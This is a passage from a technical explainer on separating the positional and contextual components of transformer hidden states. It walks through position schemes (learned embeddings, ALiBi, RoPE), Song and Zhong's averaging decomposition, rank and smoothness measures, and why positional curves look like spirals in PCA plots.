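# Separating positional and contextual components of transformer hidden states

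## How a transformer represents tokens and learns their positions

A transformer is a neural network that represents text as a sequence of vectors, or lists of numbers. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the design for machine translation, and most large language models now use some version of it. A tokenizer first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The network then holds one vector for each token and updates it layer by layer. Each vector depends on both the content of the text and the token's position, and the two influences are mixed in the same numbers. *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context* (Song and Zhong, 2024) proposed a way to separate them by averaging vectors.

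### From tokens to hidden states

A transformer uses a lookup table, learned in training, to give each token a vector called its token embedding. This vector has 768 entries in the smallest version of GPT-2 (OpenAI, 2019) and 4,096 in the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 (Meta, 2023). The embedding doesn't depend on the token's position, so if each word in "the dog bit the man" is one token, the two occurrences of "the" get identical embeddings.

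Each layer then computes an output from the vectors and adds it to them. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the running total the residual stream. At any depth, it is the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all the layers so far. Whatever a layer adds stays in the sum unless a later layer cancels it.

A hidden state is the value of this stream for one token after a given layer. We write h(c,t) for the hidden state at position t of context c, where a context is one whole input sequence. Layer 0 refers to the vectors before the first layer acts on them. GPT-2 has 12 layers plus layer 0, so the five-word sentence produces 13 × 5 = 65 hidden states.

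Each layer has two steps, and only the first, attention, moves information between tokens. Three learned matrices turn each token's hidden state into a query, a key and a value. To update "bit", the model scores each token by taking the inner product of that token's key with the query of "bit" (the sum of their entry-by-entry products) and dividing by the square root of the number of entries in the key. Suppose that, ignoring later words, "dog" scores 2, the first "the" scores 1 and "bit" itself scores 0. Softmax exponentiates these scores and divides each result by their total, which gives weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The output is the average of the three value vectors with those weights, and after one more matrix multiplication it is added to the residual stream of "bit". The information that moves between tokens therefore comes from the values, and the queries and keys only set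 the weights. Each layer runs several of these computations, called attention heads, in parallel, each with its own matrices. GPT-2 has 12 heads in every layer.

The second step is a small feed-forward network, which processes each token's vector separately and with the same weights at every position. Layer normalisation, which rescales a vector to a standard size, accompanies both steps. The 2017 design normalised the stream after each addition. Most modern models, GPT-2 and Llama among them, normalise only the copy that goes into each step, as Ning, Rangaraju and Kuo (2025), in *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction*, explain, and this leaves the running sum itself alone. One layer then amounts to two additions:

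h ← h + Attention(Norm(h))

h ← h + FeedForward(Norm(h))

The causal mask also matters a great deal for position. GPT-2 and Llama learn by predicting the next token at every position of a text at once. The prediction at "bit" must not draw on "the man", or the model could copy the answer. The causal mask prevents this by setting the scores of all later tokens to minus infinity, so that softmax gives them a weight of zero. BERT, a 2018 Google model that learns by filling in blanks, has no such mask, so every token can draw on every other.

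### Why attention alone cannot register word order

Without the mask or any information about position, a transformer cannot represent who bit whom in "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog". In both sentences, the query of "bit" is compared with the same five keys and produces the same five scores. The output is a weighted sum of the same five values, and a sum does not depend on the order of its terms. After layer 1, "bit" therefore has the same hidden state in both sentences, and so do "dog" and "man". Layer 2 starts from the same collection of vectors, so the same argument applies to it and to every later layer. *On the Geometry of Positional Encodings in Transformers* (2026) states as a theorem that reordering the input tokens reorders the outputs in the same way without otherwise changing them, a property called permutation equivariance.

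The theorem holds only without a mask, as *Deep learning for pedestrians* (2025) states. With a causal mask, "dog" can attend only to "the" and itself in the first sentence, but in the second it comes last and can attend to all five words, so its hidden states in the two sentences will generally differ. *Transformer Dissection* (2019) proves that masked attention is not permutation equivariant, so a causal model has some access to order even if its designers give it no positional information.

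### How models supply position

Most designers do not rely on the mask alone to convey position. Their schemes differ in how they encode position and, more importantly here, in where they put it. Some put position into the hidden state before layer 1, while others modify only the attention scores.

Vaswani and colleagues wrote it into the hidden state. To each token embedding they added a second vector of the same length, a positional embedding, which they computed from sines and cosines:

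PE(pos, 2i) = sin(pos / 10000^(2i/d))

PE(pos, 2i+1) = cos(pos / 10000^(2i/d))

Here pos is the position, d the length of the vector and i the number of the sine–cosine pair. The first pair is (0, 1) at position 0 and about (0.84, 0.54) at position 1, and it repeats roughly every six tokens. Later pairs repeat less often, and the slowest takes on the order of 63,000 tokens. Vaswani and colleagues chose this formula because moving a fixed number of tokens along the text corresponds to a linear operation on the vector, which they expected to make relative positions easy to learn. They also tried learning one vector per position, just as the model learns token embeddings, and got nearly identical translation results. GPT-2 and BERT both use learned positional embeddings. In these models the two occurrences of "the" already differ at layer 0, because the model has added the vector for position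 1 to one and the vector for position 4 to the other.

*Train Short, Test Long* (Press, Smith and Lewis, 2021) replaces the added position vector with ALiBi (attention with linear biases), which subtracts a penalty from each attention score in proportion to distance. For a query at position i and a key at position j, the penalty is m × (i − j), where m is a slope fixed in advance for each head. With eight heads, the slopes halve from 1/2 to 1/256. At a slope of 1/2, a token four places back has a penalty of 2, which cuts its weight relative to the current token by a factor of about 7. At 1/256 the same distance hardly matters, so some heads attend mainly to nearby tokens while others attend over long distances. BLOOM, a multilingual open model released in 2022, uses ALiBi. ALiBi does not apply the penalty to the values or add positional information to the hidden state before layer 1.

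Rotary position embedding, or RoPE, also works inside attention, but by turning vectors. Su, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *RoFormer*, proposed it. The method groups the entries of each query and key into pairs, treats each pair as a point in a plane, and rotates it by an angle proportional to the token's position. Suppose that one pair of a query and one pair of a key both equal (1, 0) and that the angle is 30 degrees per position. A query at position 5 turns by 150 degrees and a key at position 3 by 90, which leaves 60 degrees between them and an inner product of 0.5. At positions 105 and 103 the inner product is again 0.5. In general, with R(m) for the rotation at position m,

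⟨R(m)q, R(n)k⟩ = qᵀ R(n − m) k

so for a given query and key the score depends on the two positions only through their difference. Real heads have many pairs, each with its own angle. The rotation changes no vector's length, as *Higher-Dimensional Rotary Position Embedding* (2026) notes.

*Translution* (2025) describes RoPE as taking the bare token embedding as input and rotating the queries and keys but not the values. Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri (2026), in *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?*, note that the rotation leaves the residual stream unmodified. So in a rotary model, too, no positional information enters before layer 1, although position can still reach the hidden states of later layers through attention outputs. Ruscio and colleagues describe RoPE as the dominant choice in open-source language models, and Chen, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient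 Matrix Implementation for Rotary Position Embedding*, call it a core component of transformers for language, vision and 3D data.

The four pretrained models that Song and Zhong measured cover both families:

| Model | Layers | Entries per hidden state | Position scheme | Position added before layer 1 | Causal mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (124M parameters) | 12 | 768 | Learned embedding | Yes | Yes |
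| BERT | 12 | 768 | Learned embedding | Yes | No |
| BLOOM (560M) | 24 | 1,024 | ALiBi | No | Yes |
| Llama 2 (7B) | 32 | 4,096 | Rotary | No | Yes |

The two entries for BLOOM and Llama 2 need a small caveat. Some words open a text more often than others, so the average token embedding at position 1 may differ slightly from the average at position 50, even where the model adds no positional information to the embeddings.

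The remaining option is to supply no position at all, which works surprisingly well for causal models. In *Transformer Language Models without Positional Encodings Still Learn Positional Information*, Haviv, Ram and colleagues (2022) trained models of 1.3 billion parameters on the same English text with different position schemes. Perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between, was 13.10 with no position scheme, 13.05 with learned embeddings and 12.51 with ALiBi. For BERT-style models, which lack the causal mask, it was 147.18 without position and 4.06 with learned embeddings, about what one would expect from the permutation argument.

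Haviv and colleagues then trained a small separate network, a probe, to predict a token's position from its hidden state. In the causal model without a position scheme, the probe did no better than chance at the first layer. Within four layers it was beating chance, and by the middle of the network it did about as well as on the model with learned embeddings. The model's predictions also depend on word order. When the researchers shuffled the words before a chosen token, the average loss on that token rose from about 4 to about 11. They conjecture that the causal mask lets the model estimate how many tokens precede the current one. Training may not be necessary for this, since *Latent Positional Information is in the Self-Attention Variance of Transformer Language Models* (2023) reports that a probe can recover position from an untrained causal transformer given random vectors. However, the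 models without a scheme always did slightly worse in Haviv and colleagues' comparisons, and none had more than 1.3 billion parameters.

### Tools for comparing vectors

Cosine similarity measures how closely two vectors align in direction, regardless of their length. It is their inner product divided by the product of their lengths. The vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3) both have length 5 and their inner product is 24, so their cosine is 24/25, or 0.96. For (3, 4) and (−4, 3) it is 0, which means they are at right angles, or orthogonal.

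Zuo, Guerzhoy and Guerzhoy (2025), in *Position Information Emerges in Causal Transformers Without Positional Encodings*, took pairs of earlier tokens and counted how often the nearer one had the higher cosine similarity with the current token. Chance is about 0.5. On a task of reversing strings of digits, an untrained six-layer model scored 0.49 at the embeddings and 0.97 after one layer. After training, it scored 0.58 and 0.91. Nearby tokens become more similar because their attention outputs average almost the same set of earlier vectors, as at positions 20 and 21, whereas positions 5 and 21 share far fewer. However, the inputs were only about 20 tokens long, and the pattern disappeared when the initial weights were unusually large.

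Cosines compare two vectors at a time. The usual tools for describing a whole set are rank and singular values. A matrix with rows (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 3) has rank 1 because all three vectors lie on one line. Changing the last vector to (3, 3.1) raises the rank to 2, although the vectors still lie close to one line. Singular values show how close by measuring the size of the set along its strongest direction, then along the strongest direction orthogonal to that one, and so on. For the altered matrix they are about 5.35 and 0.04. When people call a large set of hidden states "low-rank", they generally mean it in the looser sense that a few large singular values are followed by a sharp drop.

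Principal component analysis (PCA) uses the same idea to draw pictures. It normally subtracts the average vector first, then finds the directions along which the points spread out most and keeps the top two or three. In the example, one coordinate along the diagonal would preserve almost all the differences between the three points. With real hidden states, PCA can reduce 768 dimensions to the two or three needed for a plot, but it discards any information in the remaining directions. Ning and colleagues point out two weaknesses: PCA assumes that the directions of greatest variance are the meaningful ones, and a few very long vectors can obscure the structure among the rest.

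The second weakness matters in practice because transformers do produce such vectors. Ning and colleagues found that in the middle layers of GPT-2 Large and LLaMA-7B, the hidden state of the first token was far longer than those of later tokens. The first token is usually also an attention sink, meaning a token that receives a large share of attention from most later tokens. Ruscio and colleagues found a head in layer 5 of Qwen-2.5-3B that places an average of 99 percent of its attention on the sink. Song and Zhong leave the first token out of their measurements and plots for this reason.

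In GPT-2 at layer 0, the vectors for the two occurrences of "the" differ only by their positional embeddings, which we can subtract because the model stores them in a table. One layer later, attention and the feed-forward step have mixed position with content, and no table lists the positional part. Llama 2 has no table of positional embeddings at all. Can we still split the vector at each layer into a part that depends on position and a part that depends on the text?

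## The decomposition into means and a remainder

Song and Zhong split the vectors by averaging. The content at position 50 varies from text to text, but the position does not, so an average over thousands of texts should keep the effect of position and cancel most of the content. For a given layer, they write every hidden state as a sum of four vectors:

h(c,t) = μ + pos(t) + ctx(c) + resid(c,t)

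With C contexts of T tokens each, the terms are:

- **μ**, the global mean: the average of all C × T hidden states.
- **pos(t)**, the positional component: the average of the C hidden states at position t, minus μ.
- **ctx(c)**, the context mean: the average of the T hidden states in context c, minus μ.
- **resid(c,t)**, the interaction term: whatever is left after subtracting the other three.

The last two terms add up to the contextual remainder, cvec(c,t), which is everything except the global mean and the positional component. Song and Zhong call the set of positional components the positional basis. They admit that "frame" would be more accurate, because the vectors in a basis must be linearly independent and the positional components often aren't.

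The formula holds exactly for any data, even random numbers, because the interaction term is defined as whatever the averages leave over. Only claims about the sizes and shapes of the parts could be false.

Statisticians call this kind of split a two-way analysis of variance. Suppose 30 students each answer the same 10 exam questions. Each score is the overall average, plus an adjustment for the question, an adjustment for the student, and a remainder. Positions correspond to questions and contexts to students. The remainder in the exam scores includes luck. A trained transformer normally gives the same hidden states whenever it processes the same text, so its interaction term contains no such luck. The term does contain the effect of the particular token at each position, which belongs neither to the whole text nor to the position, so "interaction" is a slightly misleading name.

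### A worked example

In a small example, two contexts have three tokens each, and each hidden state has two entries. Context A has hidden states (1, 2), (2, 2) and (3, 2), and context B has (1, 0), (2, 0) and (3, 0). The global mean is (2, 1) and the average at position 3 is (3, 1), so pos(3) is (1, 0). The interaction term is zero everywhere because the first entry depends only on position and the second only on context.

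Now change the last vector of B from (3, 0) to (3, 3):

| Term | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| μ | (2, 1) | (2, 1.5) |
| pos(1) | (−1, 0) | (−1, −0.5) |
| pos(2) | (0, 0) | (0, −0.5) |
| pos(3) | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
| ctx(A) | (0, 1) | (0, 0.5) |
| ctx(B) | (0, −1) | (0, −0.5) |
| resid(B,3) | (0, 0) | (0, 1) |

One unusual token has changed pos(3), so the third position now appears to raise the second entry, although that entry is 2 at every position in context A. The other positional components have changed too, because the global mean has moved. Only 1 of the 3 units we added to the token went into its own interaction term.

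With 6,400 contexts instead of two, the same change would move the average at position 3 by less than 0.0005. More contexts would not help if most texts had a similar oddity at their third token.

### Song and Zhong's measurements, and two variants

Song and Zhong ran about 6,400 sequences of 512 tokens through their four models and computed the averages separately for each layer. That length covers half of GPT-2's 1,024 positions and an eighth of Llama 2's 4,096.

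The decomposition excludes the first token because its hidden state is extremely long, but that length is largely an effect of position. Ning and colleagues fed the tokens in LLaMA-7B's vocabulary into the model one at a time, each as the first token of a sequence, and the vast majority produced very long hidden states. Dropping the first token makes the pattern among the other positions visible, but the results leave out what may be the largest positional effect in the model.

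Dong, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Context Window of Large Language Models via Decomposed Positional Vectors*, use a version with two parts. Their positional vector is simply the average hidden state at a position, with the global mean still in it, and their semantic vector is the rest. They averaged over 32,000 samples from RedPajama, an open training corpus. *Bi-Orthogonal Factor Decomposition for Vision Transformers* (2026) carries Song and Zhong's method over to image models, in which the tokens are patches of a picture, and averages over 5,000 images. It separates out the global mean but leaves the contextual remainder in one piece. The names differ more than the quantities do:

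| Quantity | Song and Zhong | Dong and colleagues | *Bi-Orthogonal Factor Decomposition* |
|---|---|---|---|
| μ | Global mean | Mean vector | Layer effect |
| pos(t) | Positional basis | Positional basis | Positional effect |
| μ + pos(t) | No separate name | Positional vector | No separate name |
| cvec(c,t) | Context mean plus interaction term | Semantic vector | Content residual |

Comparisons between positions can depend heavily on whether the positional vectors include the global mean, because a large global mean can make all positions look alike. In the original worked example, the positional vectors for positions 1 and 3 are (1, 1) and (3, 1), with a cosine of 0.89. Subtracting the global mean gives (−1, 0) and (1, 0), with a cosine of −1.

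Whether the positional component includes the global mean can also matter in experiments on the model. Dong and colleagues deleted parts of the first four tokens' vectors inside the attention step of a 1.1-billion-parameter rotary model. Deleting the positional vector raised perplexity from 6.06 to 12.28. Deleting only the positional basis, which leaves the global mean in place, raised it above 1,000, possibly because the first tokens then resembled ordinary tokens from later in the text.

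### What the average at a position measures

With unlimited text, the average at position t for a given model and corpus would be E[h | t], the expected hidden state at that position, and the positional component pos(t) would be E[h | t] − E[h]. The sum μ + pos(t) would then predict a hidden state from its position alone with the smallest possible mean squared error.

The means depend on the corpus, because a model may treat novels and computer code differently, and on what is held fixed when averaging. Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026), in *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, also separate a corpus average from a context-specific part, but they average over all occurrences of the same token, such as "October", regardless of position. Their remainder therefore includes differences between positions, while Song and Zhong's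 includes differences between tokens. What each method treats as context depends on what it holds fixed.

Averaging across texts can cancel out position effects. Suppose the first entry of the hidden state is 1, 2, 3 over three positions in one text and 3, 2, 1 in another. The entry changes with position in both texts, but its average across them is 2 at every position, so the positional component is zero and the whole effect ends up in the interaction term.

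Real models could have less extreme versions of this. In *Positional embeddings in GPT-2 lie near(ish) the surface of a hypersphere*, Gibson (2025) considers models that encode the number of the current sentence or paragraph. Token 50 may fall in the second sentence of one text and the fifth of another. The mean at position 50 would contain only the average sentence signal, and each text's deviation from that average would count as context.

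Gibson also points out that layer normalisation entangles position with content. At the first layer of GPT-2, it divides the sum of the token and positional embeddings by a factor that depends on the sum's length. If a positional embedding of length 3 is at right angles to a token embedding of length 4, their sum has length 5, and scaling the sum to length 1 shrinks the positional part to 0.6. With a token embedding of length 8, the positional part shrinks to about 0.35. The strength of the positional signal that reaches attention therefore varies between tokens, and an average over texts gives only the typical strength.

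Texts tend to open in particular ways: articles start with titles, and many code files start with licence notices. If the sequences begin where documents begin, this typical content becomes part of the positional component at early positions, and averaging over more texts does not remove it. Cutting sequences from random places in longer documents largely avoids the problem.

In causal models, a token at position 5 can draw on far less text than one at position 500. If hidden states change as a topic becomes clearer, their average will also change with position. This doesn't show that the model represents position as such, because the average cannot distinguish a signal for "position 5" from the usual effects of having only five tokens of context.

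**Sampling noise.** With a finite number of texts, the content doesn't cancel completely. If the contexts are independent, the typical error in the average at one position is

typical length of cvec / √C

With 6,400 contexts, the error is about 1/√6,400, or 1.25 percent, of the length of a typical contextual remainder. Halving it would take four times as many texts. Dong and colleagues' 32,000 samples would give an error of about 0.6 percent. Ning and colleagues, who also average hidden states over texts for some of their plots, used 128 texts for GPT-2 Large and 64 for LLaMA-7B, which would give errors of about 9 and 12.5 percent. Several sequences from the same document reduce the error less than the same number of independent sequences would.

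How much this error matters depends on the size of the positional component. If the component is as long as the contextual remainder, the error with 6,400 texts is 1.25 percent of its length, which is negligible. If it is a tenth as long, the error is an eighth of its length with 6,400 texts and exceeds its length with 64. A simple check is to split the texts in half, compute the positional components from each half, and see whether they agree.

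### A check against GPT-2's own table

At layer 0 of GPT-2, the right answer is known. Each hidden state is the token embedding e(c,t) plus the stored positional embedding w(t). Averaging over contexts and subtracting the global mean gives

pos(t) = [w(t) − w̄] + [ē(t) − ē]

Here w̄ is the average of the stored vectors over the positions measured, ē(t) is the average token embedding at position t, and ē is the average token embedding overall. The first bracket is the centred positional embedding, which the method should recover. The second is an error, which consists only of sampling noise and shrinks as 1/√C if tokens are equally common at every position. In that case, if token embeddings typically lie at a distance of 4 from their average, the error with 6,400 contexts would have a length of about 4/80, or 0.05.

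The method cannot recover w̄, because the global mean combines it with the average token embedding and averaging cannot separate the two. Centring does not change the differences between positions.

In BLOOM and Llama 2, the first bracketed term is missing at layer 0, so anything the method finds there must come from noise or uneven token frequencies.

### Averages compared with position classifiers

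An alternative is to train a classifier to predict a token's position from its hidden state, as Haviv and colleagues did. For linear classifiers, the two approaches are closely related. *LEACE* (2023), a paper about removing a chosen attribute from a network's vectors, proves that a linear classifier can achieve a lower convex loss, such as cross-entropy, than a constant guess if and only if the average vectors of the classes differ. The contextual remainder averages to zero at every position, so a linear classifier trained with such a loss cannot learn position from it.

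*Bi-Orthogonal Factor Decomposition* tested this on two image models. Linear probes could read position almost perfectly from the original vectors in early layers, but they did no better than chance on the contextual remainder. The theorem guarantees this chance-level result on the images used to compute the averages, so it is weaker evidence than the paper suggests that the method isolates position from content.

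Subtracting the positional component can leave other information about position in the hidden state. If one entry of the remainder is 1 or −1 equally often at position 1, and 3 or −3 equally often at position 2, its average is zero at both positions, but its size still identifies the position. Causal attention could plausibly produce a similar effect, since later positions can average over more tokens and such an average tends to vary less. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) warns that nonlinear classifiers may still recover an attribute after a method has made the averages equal.

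A classifier's weights can also describe position. *Into the Rabbit Hull* (Fel, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trains linear classifiers to locate patches in DINOv2, an image model from Meta, and uses the 256 weight vectors, one per patch, where Song and Zhong would use averages. Weight vectors and averages can point in quite different directions. Suppose that the averages at two positions differ by (1, 1), and that content varies independently in the two entries, with a variance of 100 in the first and 1 in the second. The best linear classifier weights the second entry 100 times as heavily because the first is so noisy, so its weights point almost straight along the second entry rather than along (1, 1).

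Averages are better for describing where hidden states lie, while classifiers are better for testing whether a token's position can be predicted from its hidden state. With enough texts, the averages at positions 200 and 201 could differ reliably even if a single hidden state were not enough to tell which of the two positions it came from.

### Measuring the size of the positional component

After we subtract the global mean, each hidden state is pos(t) + cvec(c,t). The covariance matrix, which records how much the entries vary and how they vary together, could in principle contain cross terms between the two parts. These cancel. At a fixed position, pos(t) is the same for every context and the contextual remainders sum to zero:

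Σ_c pos(t) cvec(c,t)ᵀ = pos(t) [Σ_c cvec(c,t)]ᵀ = 0

The total covariance is therefore the sum of a positional and a contextual part:

Cov(h) = Cov(pos) + Cov(cvec)

This follows from the definitions and does not determine whether individual vectors are at right angles. In the altered worked example, pos(3) is (1, 1), and the contextual remainders at position 3 are (0, −0.5) for A and (0, 0.5) for B. Their inner products with pos(3) are −0.5 and 0.5, which sum to zero although neither is zero.

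Song and Zhong measure size with what they call the relative norm. Let P be the matrix whose T columns are the positional components, and M the matrix whose C × T columns are the hidden states minus the global mean. The printed formula is

‖P‖ / ‖M‖

where ‖ ‖ stands for the largest singular value, the size of a set of vectors along its strongest direction. As printed, the comparison is uneven. Each positional component appears once in P but contributes to C columns of M. The covariance identity implies that ‖M‖ is at least √C × ‖P‖, so with 6,400 contexts the printed ratio could never exceed 1/80, or 0.0125. Multiplying by √C corrects this and gives a number between 0 and 1. A value such as 0.98 makes sense only with the correction.

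Even then, position can account for much less than 98 percent of the variance when the relative norm is 0.98. Variances are the squares of singular values, and 0.98 squared is about 0.96. That figure also compares only the strongest directions. Suppose that, in a model with 768 entries per hidden state, position contributes a variance of 96 along one direction and none elsewhere, while context contributes 4 along that direction and 1 along each of the other 767. The relative norm is √(96/100), or about 0.98, but the total variance is 867, so position accounts for only about 11 percent of it.

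The positional components and the hidden states need not vary most in the same direction. In the original worked example, the corrected relative norm is √(4/6), or about 0.82. The positional components vary only in the first entry, but the hidden states vary most in the second, where all the variation comes from context.

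## The smooth, low-rank positional curve

Song and Zhong describe the positional components of trained language models as a low-dimensional, continuous curve that often looks like a spiral in PCA plots. Low rank means that a few directions contain almost all the variation between positions. Smoothness means that neighbouring positions have similar vectors and that the similarity changes gradually with distance.

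Positional components can be low-rank without forming a smooth curve. Suppose the components for positions 2 to 512 were randomly reassigned among those positions. Their singular values would stay the same, because these don't depend on the order of the vectors, so the set would be as low-rank as before. But components at neighbouring positions would no longer resemble each other, and the curve through them in order of position would be jagged.

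### Measuring rank

The ordinary rank of a set of measured vectors is not very useful here, because sampling noise spreads in every direction. Song and Zhong use two measures that account for this noise.

The stable rank is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest squared singular value. For singular values 10, 9, 2 and 1, it is

(100 + 81 + 4 + 1) / 100 = 1.86

although the ordinary rank is 4. The two small values barely count. Points spread evenly around a circle have two equal singular values and a stable rank of exactly 2. However, so does a set with one singular value of 10 and a hundred of 1, since (100 + 100)/100 is also 2. A stable rank of 2 therefore means that the strongest direction contains half of the total squared size, and it leaves open how many directions share the other half.

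The other measure counts the singular values that stand out from the noise. People often do this by plotting the values in descending order and looking for a bend. *ScreeNOT* (Donoho, Gavish and Romanov, 2020) replaces this judgement with a calculated threshold. It treats the data as the sum of a low-rank matrix and noise, and looks for the cutoff at which the singular values above it give the most accurate reconstruction of the low-rank part. In the simplest case, where the matrix is large and square and the noise is independent with columns of average length 1, the best cutoff is 4/√3, about 2.31. For other kinds of noise, the user supplies a generous upper limit on the rank, and the method estimates the noise from the singular values beyond that limit.

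The resulting count can differ from the true rank. In one example from Donoho and colleagues, a 500 × 500 matrix has a true rank of 4, with singular values 4, 3, 2 and 1. The best reconstruction keeps only three directions, because the fourth would add more noise than signal. They note that other methods may be better for counting the real directions.

The noise in positional components is mainly sampling error, so a weak direction that is undetectable with 600 texts may be detectable with 6,400. The estimated rank is therefore best read as the number of directions detectable with a given amount of data. A curve whose singular values decrease gradually may have no definite rank.

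### Measuring smoothness

To measure smoothness, Song and Zhong scale each positional component to length 1 and compute the inner products between all pairs. The result is the Gram matrix, whose entry in row s and column t is the cosine similarity between positions s and t. If the components for three positions are (1, 0), (0.8, 0.6) and (0, 1), the matrix is

| | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 |
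|---|---|---|---|
| Position 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Position 2 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Position 3 | 0 | 0.6 | 1 |

On a smooth curve, the entries change gradually along every row and column, so an image of the matrix looks blurred.

The discrete cosine transform measures this blurring. It rewrites a list of values as a sum of cosine waves, starting with a constant, then a wave that completes half a cycle over the list, then one that completes a full cycle, and so on. The list 3, 1, −1, −3 falls steadily, and the half-cycle wave accounts for 99.5 percent of its sum of squares. When the numbers are reordered as 3, −3, 1, −1, they jump up and down, and that wave's share drops to 12 percent. For a Gram matrix, the transform runs along the rows and columns, and the low-frequency share is the fraction of the total sum of squares that comes from the slowest few waves in each direction.

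For comparison, if the positional components were all orthogonal, their Gram matrix would have ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and every frequency would contribute equally. With about 500 positions, the ten lowest frequencies would account for only about 2 percent of the total.

### Results for GPT-2 and BERT

Song and Zhong's rank estimates for GPT-2 and BERT range from about 9 to 18, in a space of 768 dimensions. GPT-2's stable rank is close to 2, so much of the variation lies along very few of these directions. The low-frequency shares for GPT-2 are:

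| Lowest frequencies included | Share of GPT-2's Gram matrix |
|---|---|
| 1 | 39.4% |
| 3 | 95.4% |
| 10 | 99.7% |

By both measures, GPT-2's curve is smooth and low-rank, and the difference from the 2 percent for unrelated vectors is very large. BERT's curve is about as low-rank but less smooth. BERT's Gram matrix also contains higher frequencies, so the similarity between two positions partly rises and falls as the distance between them grows.

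GPT-2's positional embeddings are learned, and they acquire this smoothness during training. Nothing in the architecture ties the vector for position 200 to the one for position 201. Random vectors in 768 dimensions are nearly orthogonal, so without training, neighbouring positions would not have similar vectors.

Vaswani and colleagues' fixed sinusoidal embedding is a good comparison because we can calculate its properties directly. The cosine between two of its vectors depends only on the distance between their positions. For vectors with 768 entries, it is about 0.44 for positions a hundred tokens apart and 0.68 for positions ten apart. For neighbours it is about 0.97, so the embedding is smooth by the simple test of comparing neighbours.

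The sinusoidal embedding is not low-rank in the way GPT-2's curve is. Over 512 positions, its fastest wave completes about 81 cycles, and nearly a quarter of its sine–cosine pairs complete more than ten. Waves that complete different whole numbers of cycles are orthogonal to each other, and the embedding contains waves whose cycle counts are close to most of the whole numbers from 1 to 81. Each of these waves needs two directions, one for the sine and one for the cosine, so the embedding spreads over more than a hundred directions. GPT-2 could have learned a table like this, but training produced a curve made almost entirely of slow waves.

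Positional components are not always low-rank. In the image model DINOv2, Fel and colleagues found that the positional vectors had a high rank in the early layers but occupied only about two dimensions in the last layers. Two dimensions are natural for an image, where each patch has a row and a column. The early-layer result comes from their classifier weights and may not carry over exactly to averages.

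### Why a smooth curve is nearly low-rank

Theorem 1 of Song and Zhong connects the first two claims. Let G be the Gram matrix for T positions, and let F be a table with T rows and k columns that contains the k slowest waves of the cosine transform. The theorem states that, for any whole number m, some k × k matrix B satisfies

(1/T) ‖G − F B Fᵀ‖ ≤ 6/(8k)^m × D_m

The left side is the error from replacing G with a combination of k slow waves. The bars again denote the largest singular value, which is at most T for a Gram matrix of unit vectors, so an error of 1 is large after dividing by T. D_m measures roughness using the differences between neighbouring entries of the matrix for m = 1, the differences between those differences for m = 2, and so on. These are scaled by the sequence length so that they behave like derivatives.

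The factor in front of D_m shrinks quickly:

| | k = 3 | k = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| m = 1 | 0.25 | 0.075 |
| m = 2 | 0.010 | 0.00094 |
| m = 3 | 0.00043 | 0.000012 |

If D_2 is 1, three waves reproduce the Gram matrix to within about 1 percent. If D_2 is 100, the bound for three waves is about 100 percent, which is almost uninformative, and the bound for ten waves is still about 9 percent. The theorem is informative only when the curve is smooth enough to keep D_m moderate.

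The proof works because taking differences magnifies fast waves more than slow ones. A single row of the matrix can be written as a sum of cosines, with position measured as a fraction of the whole sequence. A cosine that completes j half-cycles has a maximum slope of πj times its height. Taking differences once therefore multiplies its height by about πj, and doing so m times multiplies it by about (πj)^m. For ten half-cycles and m = 2, the factor is nearly 1,000. If the result is no larger than D_m, the original wave's height was at most about D_m/1,000. The same reasoning applies to every fast wave, so dropping all of them causes only a small error. The full proof applies this argument along both the rows and the columns.

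A cosine transform treats the data as if it were reflected at each end of the sequence, which avoids a sudden jump from the last position back to the first. The reflection can still create a sharp corner if the values are changing quickly at an end, and the roughness measure has to include that corner.

The approximation F B Fᵀ has rank at most k, and the Gram matrix has the same rank as the vectors it comes from. GPT-2's Gram matrix consists almost entirely of a few slow waves, so its low rank follows and adds little independent evidence. Low rank doesn't imply slow waves, as the shuffled positions showed.

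### Why the plots look like spirals

Suppose that the first three coordinates of a PCA plot are the three slowest waves, with half a cycle, a full cycle and one and a half cycles over the sequence. At five points along the text, their values are:

| Fraction of the text | Half cycle | Full cycle | One and a half cycles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1/4 | 0.71 | 0 | −0.71 |
| 1/2 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
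| 3/4 | −0.71 | 0 | 0.71 |
| 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 |

Plotting the first wave against the second gives a U shape, which is exactly a parabola. The first against the third gives an S shape, and the second against the third gives a loop that crosses itself. In three dimensions, the curve looks like part of a spiral from many angles. It is a Lissajous curve, meaning that its coordinates are all sinusoids.

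A more regular spiral needs two waves of the same frequency, a quarter of a cycle apart. Plotted against each other, they trace a circle. If their heights gradually shrink, the circle winds inwards, and if a third coordinate changes steadily, the circle becomes a helix, the known shape of GPT-2's table of input embeddings.

*Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski et al., 2026) shows how such waves can arise in word embeddings for ordered concepts, such as months and years. It proves that if the statistical association between two words depends only on the distance between them, the principal components of the embeddings are sinusoids. Months form a closed cycle, so their sines and cosines come in pairs of equal frequency and produce a circle. For a sequence with two ends, such as historical years, the paper assumes that the association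 fades exponentially with distance and derives alternating sines and cosines of rising frequency. The predictions closely match embeddings trained on Wikipedia and the internal vectors of large language models.

Positions in a text also have two ends. The mathematics would apply to positional components whose similarity depended mainly on distance, although Karkada and colleagues did not study token position. They also offer a reason why a model might use more than one wave. When they used a linear probe to predict the year from the embedding, adding each faster wave improved the resolution. A wave that completes half a cycle over 500 tokens hardly changes from one token to the next, so faster waves help to tell neighbouring positions apart.

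The positional curve may also bend because a curved path can keep many positions apart without making any of their vectors especially long. If the positional components were evenly spaced along a straight line, those near the ends would be very long, and layer normalisation would shrink any hidden state that contained one. This explanation doesn't favour a spiral over other curved shapes.

### Does PCA create the spiral?

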